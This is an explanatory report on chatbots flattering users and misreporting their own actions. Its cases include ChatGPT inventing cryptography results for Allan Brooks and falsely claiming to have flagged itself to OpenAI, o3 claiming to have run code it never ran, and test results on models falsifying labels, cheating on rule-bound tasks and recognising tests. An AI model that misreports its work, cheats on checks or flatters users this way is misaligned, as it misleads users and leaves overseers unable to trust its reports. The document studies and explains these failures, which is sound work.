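| Spread between repeats | Standard deviation of the estimates for one person | 0, so the answers look perfectly reliable |
| Upward bias | Average of estimate minus test score | +35 points |

A user who repeats the prompt and gets the same range each time has checked only the third row.

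No published study appears to have checked IQ estimates from chat histories against measured IQ scores. The closest study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested estimates of personality. Four models estimated people's traits from 555 interviews about their recent experiences, and the researchers compared the estimates with the people's answers to a short questionnaire. When GPT-4.1 Mini rated 50 of the interviews three times, its conscientiousness scores were perfectly consistent, but its best correlation with people's own answers on that trait was only 0.25.

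Of the 518 people with complete questionnaires, the models also put nearly 300 too many in the "high" category for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The models were rating transcripts, not talking to the users, so scores can be inflated even outside a conversation. The errors didn't always flatter people. About 400 participants rated themselves high on having an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 Mini rated fewer than 100 that way.

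A test of IQ estimates could separate flattery from poor judgment by presenting the same chats twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the chats consistently scored higher when presented as the user's own, the difference would measure how much flattery adds to the scores. The researchers could also drop the request for an "inspiring close" to see whether the scores fall.

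## Invented test results for Allan Brooks's mathematical theory

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, that he had founded a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. It praised him much as it had praised the users who asked about their rarity or IQ, but it also told him that his theory had passed tests.

Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his suit against OpenAI. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman analyzed it for the New York Times in August 2025, using a transcript that was 3,000 pages long, according to Futurism.

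### From pi to a patent in two days

*Man vs. Machine*, a feature in Toronto Life (Milton, 2026), gives the fullest chronology. On May 6, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, and that night he asked ChatGPT about it. He said that existing math seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and agreed that math tends to work in two dimensions.

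That is false. Mathematicians work in any number of dimensions, and Einstein's theory of relativity uses four. Brooks had made a reasonable beginner's mistake, and ChatGPT built on it.

Brooks then wondered whether numbers might change over time. ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" and was saying what the most advanced thinkers were only starting to whisper. They had exchanged 36 messages since his first question about pi.

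Mathematicians already describe change with functions. A function for temperature gives a number for each moment, perhaps 15 degrees at noon and 12 at midnight. The temperature changes, but the numbers 15 and 12 don't. A theory in which 15 itself changes would need rules for how it changes and whether 3 × 5 still equals 15 afterward. The messages that Milton and the complaint quote contain no such rules for the theory, which was soon named "chronoarithmics".

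The mathematician Terence Tao found the claims nonsensical, according to *Galaxy Brain*, StationLM's summary of a podcast episode featuring Hill.

Brooks had doubts from the start. When ChatGPT suggested he write a manifesto, he objected that he hadn't finished high school, and it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Leonardo had little schooling, but he trained for years in a painter's workshop. His example shows that people can do great work without a diploma, but it isn't evidence that any particular person without one has done so.

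By the evening of May 8, ChatGPT was saying that the theory was worth patenting and that tech companies, universities and research labs might license it. Brooks told a friend he could become wealthy from licensing. Canadian patent law excludes abstract theorems, so he would have needed a working application. The only outside opinions he had came from four enthusiastic friends who had seen screenshots.

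### Real code and invented success

ChatGPT, which Brooks had nicknamed Lawrence, proposed testing the theory on the knapsack problem. Someone has a bag that can hold a limited weight and a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and wants to pack the most valuable combination that fits. In symbols:

maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ, while keeping w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ W

Here v is an item's value, w is its weight, W is the weight limit, and x is 1 if the item goes in the bag and 0 otherwise. Fifty items allow about a quadrillion combinations. Some methods avoid trying them all, but hard cases can still take a very long time. Researchers publish sample problems with known best answers, so anyone with a new method can compare its results and speed with those of existing methods.

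ChatGPT proposed letting the items' values and weights change over time. This replaces the knapsack problem with a different one, so a good result on the new problem wouldn't show any progress on the original.

ChatGPT wrote Python programs and showed Brooks how to run them on Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser. He had no training in computer science and didn't know what the code did. His old laptop sometimes worked for hours, and while he waited, ChatGPT predicted that the theory would explain consciousness and time travel.

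ChatGPT next suggested cryptography, where the invented results mattered most. Hill and Freedman found that it first wrote real programs to crack codes, then falsely reported success when these made little progress.

Someone who can't read code has trouble noticing a switch from real computing to invented results. A program might run and print "key recovered" only because it contains a line that prints those words. Or a chatbot might describe a successful run that never took place. In both cases the user sees a technical-looking report, and the hours of real computing beforehand make it more believable.

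Early successes on small puzzles can also mislead, even if they are real. A 20-bit key has about a million possible values, and a computer making a billion guesses per second can try them all in a thousandth of a second. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take more than 10 billion trillion years. Milton writes that ChatGPT started with simple puzzles before announcing that it and Brooks had cracked modern cryptography.

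On May 13, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. Its answer, reproduced in the complaint, included the statement "You've cracked 1024-bit keys." That length is typical of RSA, an older encryption system whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. The factors are much easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of 3,233 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233. ChatGPT's message included no factors. If Brooks's program had factored a 1,024-bit number, he could have sent the two factors to any cryptographer, who could have checked them in less than a second.

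ChatGPT instead cited the fact that Brooks had been fixing syntax errors and adjusting how the program used his computer's processors. It told him that he wouldn't be doing this if the project were just a story, and that the struggle "proves it's real". The errors were presumably real, but they weren't evidence that the program worked, since programs that don't work also have errors.

Two days later, Brooks was telling experts on LinkedIn that his system had "successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms". Cryptographers designed these to withstand quantum computers, using different mathematical problems from RSA. Even a real break of 1,024-bit RSA keys wouldn't have shown that those algorithms were insecure.

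The invented results also became part of ChatGPT's context and affected what it wrote afterward. Brooks asked it for a reality check about 50 times, but these weren't independent tests, because its context was full of its own earlier assurances.

### Warnings that nobody answered

ChatGPT urged Brooks to alert the authorities. On May 15, nine days after his question about pi, he contacted the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others, and sent them disclosure packages that ChatGPT had prepared. He also followed its advice to add "independent cryptography researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously.

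Almost nobody replied to Brooks, perhaps because security agencies and professors ignore many messages from strangers with extraordinary claims. ChatGPT instead told him that people weren't responding because his discoveries were so serious, and on May 17 it said that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". He began checking for strangers when he took his son to school.

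ChatGPT counted experts' silence in the theory's favor, and presumably would have counted an interested reply the same way. One cryptography expert did respond, sending puzzles for Brooks to crack. This was a much better test than anything ChatGPT had proposed, because the expert could recognize a wrong answer. The expert then stopped responding.

Brooks's older brother also told him to snap out of it. ChatGPT assured Brooks that he wasn't delusional and that every claim had come from "testable, repeatable logic". By late May it claimed to have used chronoarithmics to decode a radio signal from deep space, and Brooks was writing to astronomers.

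Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's automated classifiers on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers flagged 91% of the messages for affirming that Brooks was unique, 86% for unwavering agreement and 83% for excessive validation. Adler cautioned that the rates varied from one conversation to another. The classifiers measure flattery and agreement and do not check whether a reported test took place.

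### Two answers from Gemini

Soon after the warning about surveillance, Brooks described his theory to Google's Gemini. It replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern Einstein, with a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". ChatGPT agreed with Gemini, and Brooks was briefly reassured.

On May 24, Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realized that his earlier prompts were leading, so this time he asked a hypothetical question. If he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency, how likely was it to be incorrect? Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It added that ChatGPT was more likely to have misunderstood the problem and mirrored its user's excitement.

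Gemini's first answer described how impressive the theory would be if it worked, and its second estimated how likely it was to work, so the two answers don't contradict each other. Brooks needed the second kind of answer, but it was easy to read the first as an endorsement.

The new chat may have helped too, because it contained none of the earlier enthusiasm. The new question also wasn't perfectly neutral, because asking for the odds that something is incorrect invites doubt. Gemini may have followed the slant of the question both times and been right only once. Brooks changed the wording and started a new chat at the same time, so we can't tell from his experience which change mattered more. Someone could test this by asking Gemini both versions of the question in many new chats and comparing the answers.

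If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* says Brooks escaped partly because he asked a different model. That did help, but a second chatbot can also join in, as one did on his first attempt.

Brooks later asked Gemini whether ChatGPT had really been doing the calculations, and Gemini said it was "extremely, astronomically, fundamentally impossible" that ChatGPT had solved the puzzles it claimed to have solved. Gemini was right to doubt the results, but it was more certain than its evidence allowed, because it had no access to ChatGPT's systems and couldn't check what they had run.

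Brooks spent the next half hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other. ChatGPT defended the theory at first, then gave in and apologized. It also falsely claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI.

### Disputed details and the lawsuit

The complaint quotes the transcript at length, but it is one side's argument in a lawsuit, and it differs from Toronto Life's account in several places:

| Detail | Milton | Tech Justice Law Project |
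|---|---|---|
| Length of the episode | 19 days | 21 days, although it spreads the reality checks over four weeks |
| Title added to LinkedIn | Independent cryptography researcher | Independent security researcher |
| Gemini's response | Praise first, rejection later | Rejection only |

Most of these differences are minor, but leaving out the first consultation with Gemini makes it look as if ChatGPT had a fault that Gemini lacked.

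The 300 hours average more than 14 hours a day over 21 days, and Brooks was still working remotely at his job. The total may include time when the chat was open while he waited for code to finish.

Brooks's clinical state is harder to establish. The complaint says that ChatGPT caused delusions in a man with no previous mental illness, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, writing for the website of a psychiatry podcast, also say he had no psychiatric history. But his history doesn't show whether he was delusional in May. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Brooks dismissed his brother's warning and feared that a black van was coming for him, which fits that definition. But he also kept asking whether the theory was real, and abandoned it the same day that Gemini gave him good reasons to. He was sleeping badly and smoking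 a lot of cannabis, both of which can contribute to paranoia. According to Milton, ChatGPT encouraged the smoking.

OpenAI's intent is also disputed. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly designed ChatGPT to be deceptive and addictive, but the transcript doesn't show what the developers intended. The complaint also confuses two meanings of "memory". It defines ChatGPT's feature for remembering users as a model's tendency to reproduce passages from its training data.

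OpenAI had begun withdrawing its especially sycophantic April update about a week before Brooks asked about pi. According to the complaint, the withdrawal didn't protect him. The transcript supports this, since ChatGPT was still praising him extravagantly in late May.

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025 for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants damages and changes to the product, including warnings about psychological dependency and independent audits. The case became part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, JCCP 5431, on February 3, 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. OpenAI hadn't filed a defense when Toronto Life published its article in March. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take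 Their Fight* reports that families suing the company over deaths have since taken their cases to a San Francisco courtroom. No ruling on Brooks's own claims appears to have been published.

OpenAI's support staff wrote to Brooks that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed a critical failure in its safeguards. In October 2025, a spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. OpenAI later called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It says its work on GPT-5, the successor to the model Brooks used, cut improper responses to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%. That figure doesn't measure how often the newer model invents test results for someone who seems calm and curious, as Brooks did when he first asked about pi.

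### Ordinary problems presented as news

In October 2026, Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media described a milder version of the same pattern. He had received dozens of emails that chatbots had evidently written, many of them from people with routine technical problems. In *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026), he reports that ChatGPT increasingly tells such people they have found something newsworthy.

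One was a man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account and 13 years of photos and videos. He asked ChatGPT whether there was a way to email Meta, Instagram's owner. ChatGPT eventually recommended contacting journalists, supplied Koebler's address and wrote the email. Someone else asked 404 Media and seven other news organizations for an "independent investigation" into why their iPhone had no Verizon service. An Italian painter who had lost accounts with Meta attached a "nine-screenshot evidence dossier".

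A Texas entrepreneur complained that his ChatGPT assistant, "Captain NORBERTA", was sometimes unreliable and that he had lost time double-checking its work. The assistant wrote the email to Koebler and prepared a press release, a first-person statement and a "verified evidence appendix". As with Brooks's disclosure packages, these documents looked like the product of an investigation.

Most of these problems were presumably real, unlike Brooks's supposed breaking of encryption, but ChatGPT exaggerated their importance. The man in Russia had lost his account, and the iPhone may well have had no signal. ChatGPT's advice wasn't always foolish, since big technology companies make it very hard to reach a human, and Koebler says that some of the AI-written tips he receives are of legitimate public concern.

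Koebler bases his account on the emails, the senders' replies and a handful of shared ChatGPT conversations, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. People who get ordinary advice from ChatGPT, such as to restart their phones, have no reason to write to him. After the article appeared, he received many more such emails. In *Behind the Blog* (Cole, 2026), a column he shares with colleagues, he added that the chats often named several journalists, and some also suggested lawyers or academic researchers.

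Kashmir Hill had already noticed something similar among people in much greater distress. ChatGPT repeatedly told users caught up in conspiracy theories to contact Hill, calling her "empathetic" and "grounded", according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users*.

One suspended account could be part of an important story if thousands of other people lost theirs through the same error. A reporter can look for those people, and ChatGPT can search the web for similar complaints. But one user's screenshots can't show whether the problem is widespread, even if ChatGPT organizes them into a dossier.

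## False statements chatbots make about their own actions and accuracy

When Allan Brooks stopped believing in his mathematical theory, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that the company would log and review it. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found this exchange while reading Brooks's chats and described it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (October 2025). The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints a long extract.

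Brooks was suspicious and asked for proof. ChatGPT replied that phrases such as "report yourself" automatically trigger "a critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also triggered one manually, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. When Brooks asked about the report's status a few hours later, ChatGPT said the session had produced "multiple critical flags" and was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

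ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent a conversation to a human reviewer, which it couldn't do. It also couldn't see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything automatically.

Adler knew how these systems worked, but ChatGPT was so insistent that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. According to Nolan, Adler asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT had not. Most users can't check that way, and someone who believes a report has gone through has little reason to send another. Another user, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

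Brooks did write to OpenAI's support staff himself. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Users can report a conversation from the message itself or through a web form, according to an OpenAI help page.

Adler found these false reports by reading. The classifiers he ran on one of Brooks's conversations couldn't have found them. Those classifiers, which OpenAI developed with MIT and released publicly, use a language model to judge whether a message shows a particular behavior. They flagged most of ChatGPT's messages for flattery or agreement, including 81.8% for constant positivity, according to a chart reproduced by Tech Justice Law Project.

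### Code that o3 never ran

The first systematic account of such claims had appeared six months earlier, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so.

A user asked o3 for a large prime number. o3 supplied one and said it had generated and tested it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake and said it could no longer recover the original. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the result into its answer.

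The researchers first noticed o3's false claims about its actions in their own chats with the model. They then had another AI model play the user in many more conversations, and used software to search the transcripts for similar claims. OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

One possible reason is that training rewarded o3 for correct answers without checking its account of how it got them. Another is that the software discarded o3's private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had to either admit that it didn't know or make up a plausible story. That story may have included running code because o3 had learned from a lot of text by programmers, who usually did run some code when asked the same question. Transluce offered explanations like these as hypotheses, since it couldn't examine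 how OpenAI had trained the model.

The user caught the mistake because the prime number was easy to check. But a correct answer wouldn't have shown that o3 had run any code. A chatbot that says it used Python to multiply 17 by 24 could give the correct answer, 408, without running any code.

Chatbots also make false claims about work they are supposedly still doing. In *Complaint Regarding Misleading Information and Repeated Errors*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes asking ChatGPT for a 3D design file and a published website. ChatGPT promised one delivery first in three days, then the next day, then in about an hour, before saying that it couldn't make what the user wanted.

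A model does nothing between replies unless the product has started a separate task for it. Some products now do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, has an appendix on always-on agents called dots. The statement "I'm still working on it" may therefore be true in one product and false in another, so users have to check for the task or the file.

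### Tests of newer models

OpenAI now tests for false reports of this kind before it releases a model. In one evaluation, models do coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and OpenAI counts the misleading final messages, including false claims about completed actions, tool access, checks and background work. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

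In a simpler test, a model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool doesn't work. It fails if it doesn't acknowledge the problem in its final message. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

These are big improvements, but users can't infer from the test rates how often a chatbot will mislead them. The coding tasks were unusually likely to prompt deception, and OpenAI left out the instructions it normally gives its products to discourage it.

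OpenAI also had both models redo the last step of 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions. An automated monitor flagged lower-severity problems in 13.6% of Astra's attempts and 19.5% of Sol's. These problems typically involve overstated confidence or success, but the figures also include other misbehavior.

Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tested Astra on a simulated research task in which a model could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest setting, so Apollo doesn't consider the low rate strong evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

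Asking a model what it did is an unreliable check for other developers' models too. The British government's AI Security Institute gave models cybersecurity challenges with rules about what they could attack. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some reported the action accurately but said it was allowed, which the institute thinks may reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules.

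A false report can therefore be a mistake, so testing for dishonesty requires evidence of what the model would otherwise say. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a question neutrally and then again in a situation that pressures the model to answer differently. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate, while one that answers correctly only when asked neutrally is dishonest. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest. The test works less well for o3's imaginary programs, because a model with no record of how it reached an answer may have nothing accurate to report.

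Small misstatements can also grow when models read each other's reports. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents that emailed charities about a tool they had made. One charity, Heifer, replied that it couldn't accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It later told another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, and at one point it credited the testing to Heifer's senior director. In fact, o3 had done the testing. The agents still had Heifer's original email, but they kept building on Claude's summary.

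### What "95% sure" means

Chatbots also make claims about how likely they are to be right. When a model writes that it is 95% sure, it ordinarily generates the "95" like any other text, without looking up how often it has answered similar questions correctly. The number can still be informative, because the model may have learned which kinds of question are hard, and developers can train it to state lower confidence where it makes more mistakes.

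The model also computes a probability for the answer itself. If asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and then write that it is 90% sure. Users usually see only the written figure, though developers can inspect the computed probability. Even the computed probability isn't exactly the chance that the answer is right, since a model can split its probability among several wordings of one answer or give a high probability to a common misconception.

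Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To measure it, researchers collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

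A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

calibration error = (0.60 × 15) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.10 × 0) = 12 points

When this chatbot gives its confidence as 95%, it is wrong 20% of the time. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would still be wrong 5% of the time, so a single wrong answer wouldn't have revealed this overconfidence.

Confidence figures can be well calibrated without being useful. This chatbot got 75 of the 100 questions right, so it could reduce its calibration error to zero by claiming 75% confidence every time, but those figures wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

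In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gave models about 2,500 very hard academic questions and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-4o got 2.7% right. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy and gives large gaps extra weight, was 89 points. The researchers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which made those models look especially overconfident. GPT-5, released later, was still far too confident, with about 25% right and an error of 50 points.

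Models seem to judge their own accuracy better when they reason before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that didn't reason, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Models can also misjudge work they have just finished. In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked chatbots to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. An older version of Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right. It averaged fewer than one but afterward estimated that it had got more than 14. It couldn't check its score without an answer key, but the attempt should not have raised its estimate.

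A chatbot might instead quote an error rate for its answers as a whole. That figure has to come from someone's tests, and the published number can change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Both Astra figures are real test results, but a chatbot that quoted either one as the chance of error in a particular answer would be overstating what it shows, since a chatbot is much more likely to get a question about an obscure relative wrong than one about the capital of France.

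### Why a confession is also generated text

After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT eventually wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight" because it saw "logic, pattern, and structure", and that its training was meant "to help construct, not to deceive". It also listed what had happened to Brooks, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies. Brooks's lawsuit presents these messages as an acknowledgment of manipulation and argues that they show OpenAI knew what he was going through.

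ChatGPT generated the confession in the same way as the earlier praise. By then its context contained Brooks's accusations, which made an apology a likely continuation. The list of consequences could still be accurate, because a model can summarize what a user has told it, but the list doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read the conversation. ChatGPT's explanation of its motives is even weaker evidence, because the transcript doesn't record what caused it to write what it did.

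Agreeing with an accusation can also be sycophantic, as when Claude admitted to flattering Zorina Khan and flattered Khan again in the same reply. A chatbot accused of deliberate deception may admit to it even if it only made an ordinary error.

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, Claude falsely said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from.

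### Evidence that some self-reports are accurate

A self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on the model's internal state, rather than on text that anyone could read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this dependence by changing Claude's internal state directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked Claude whether it noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

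With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 runs without an injection, so it wasn't just saying yes. In some successful runs, it reported that something was unusual before writing anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own reply.

Lindsey also made Claude give answers that didn't fit the question, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the earlier part of the conversation, Claude more often said that it had meant the word. It was evidently using some information about its earlier internal state, but it still made up a reason for saying the word.

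Models can also have some information about their own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of a reply. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behavior correctly about 48% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, was correct only about 32% of the time after training on records of Llama's behavior. Llama therefore seemed to have information about itself that the records didn't provide, although its advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

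In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of risky choices that were never labeled as risky. The model then accurately described itself as a risk-taker.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models to judge sentences and compared the judgments with the probabilities the models gave the same sentences. They found no evidence of introspection, because a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a very similar model's. Introspection seems to depend heavily on the model and the question, so a correct self-report about one thing is weak evidence that a model's other self-reports are correct.

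None of these experiments involved asking a chatbot whether it had contacted its maker or run a program. If the product puts a record of the model's tool use into the context, the model can answer by reading the record, without introspection. Users can also look for the record, since a search result or program output shown by the software is much better evidence than the chatbot's claim that the search or program ran.

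Developers can also train models to report their own actions more honestly. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model answers and then writes a separate report listing any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting to a shortcut doesn't lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This was an early experiment, and the method depends on the model recognizing what it did wrong. A model that misunderstands the rules, as some may have in the British cheating tests, can leave a violation out of an otherwise honest report.

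## Invented credentials in biographies, references and résumés

Nearly all the invented ranks, IQ scores and test results in the earlier cases flattered the user. But ChatGPT has also falsely told an ordinary Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his own children. Whether a model invents flattering or damaging things about someone may depend mostly on what the user asks for. References, résumés and cover letters are a useful place to start because they call for praise.

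### Reference letters

A convincing reference letter needs details about the person, and if the user supplies only a name, the model has to invent them. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for 120 letters based on little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. ChatGPT added details that were not in the prompts. It credited Joseph, a 22-year-old student, with volunteering and joining engineering clubs, and called him a "natural leader". It described Kelly, a student of the same age, as "well-liked" and good at teamwork.

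In the main experiment, the researchers gave biographies from Wikipedia to ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model from Stanford University. They swapped the names and genders so that a man and a woman could have the same career. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable reference letters and Alpaca produced 4,228.

To find invented content, they split each letter into sentences, used another model to check whether each one followed from the biography, and counted any that didn't as hallucinated. This broad definition includes a made-up award, but also a stock phrase like "a joy to work with", which no biography could prove.

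Other models then classified the sentences by whether they were formal, positive and "agentic", meaning that they described someone who leads and takes initiative. In ChatGPT's letters for men, the invented sentences were more formal and more positive than the complete letters. In its letters for women, the invented sentences were less agentic than the complete letters. One pair of letters about the same comedy career praised the man's "natural comedic talent" and the woman's "infectious personality".

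Wan and colleagues concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they hallucinate. Their tests support this less clearly than it seems, because they checked for a difference in only one direction for each gender. They tested whether the invented sentences were more positive than the whole letter for men and less positive for women. The p-values for women were 1.00 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Alpaca. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 means the difference went the other way, so the invented sentences were apparently more positive than the whole letter for women too. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's invented sentences were less agentic for men as well as women.

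The complete letters did differ by gender, and ChatGPT's were significantly more positive and more agentic for men. But the details both models invented tended to be favorable whoever the letter was about, which matters more for the question of flattery.

### Résumés that gain qualifications

Résumé tools make invention easier to measure, because researchers can compare the new version with the original. For *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) wrote ten fictional résumés and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 adapt each one to two job ads, three times per ad. Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked for claims that the original didn't support, using the original and a list of plausible qualifications that the candidate lacked.

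| Model and method | Résumés with an unsupported claim | Unsupported claims per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt | 96.7% | 6.80 |
| Sonnet 4.6, prompt with strict rules against additions | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ordinary prompt, then human correction | 75.0% | 2.82 |
| Claude Fable 5, ordinary prompt | 90.0% | 4.65 |

The 60 résumés Sonnet wrote with the ordinary prompt contained 408 unsupported claims. Of these, 237 were new, 81 were altered versions of real claims, and 57 came from the list of qualifications the candidates lacked. Sonnet also dropped limiting words such as "basic", which hid that a skill was only at beginner level.

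Takano did the human correction alone, using a checklist of each candidate's real claims. This removed every invented identity but missed about 45% of the cases where a claim had been added or a qualifier dropped. Applicants know their own careers better than any reviewer does, but they could easily miss the loss of a word like "basic" when skimming a polished résumé.

Each job ad also included a requirement that the candidate didn't meet. With the ordinary prompt, Sonnet's résumés implied that the candidate met it 47% of the time. This was most common when the requirement was close to the candidate's real experience, as when a résumé presented marketing work as employer-branding strategy. Fable 5, the newer model, made this error in only 2 of 19 cases, or about 11%. The exact rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the result suggests that newer models may have improved more at avoiding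 this error than at sticking to the facts in general.

Takano had left names and contact details off the résumés for privacy, and Sonnet made up identities in six of the 60. A fictional name doesn't make an applicant look better. The model supplied one because résumés normally have a name at the top.

The study shows that these tools often inflate a résumé, but it wasn't designed to compare inflation with errors that make an applicant look worse, such as leaving out a true achievement. Its categories mostly cover additions and exaggerations, though a separate check found that the tools dropped about 2.4% of the candidates' real claims under the ordinary prompt. The résumés were also fictional, and the automated judge was right on 18 of the 20 outputs that Takano checked by hand.

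In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) tested three small, older models on 25 fictional résumés. Without safeguards, the models made between 2.48 and 5.36 detectable errors per résumé. At least 79% of these involved cloud computing services that the original job description didn't mention. In one example, a model replaced a candidate's experience with Amazon's data tools with experience in Microsoft's. Because the candidate loses a real skill and gains a false one, the change is flattering only if the employer uses Microsoft's tools.

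Some other errors were anachronisms. A model might credit someone with using LangChain, a programming tool released in late 2022, in a job that ended in 2021. An interviewer who knows the tool could spot this immediately.

Indukuri and Agrawal also warn about invented percentages, such as "Reduced API latency by 90%" in a job description that originally had no performance figures. But their automatic fabrication check covered only company names and job titles, so their error rates don't include invented percentages. These are especially risky on a résumé because an employer may ask how the applicant measured them.

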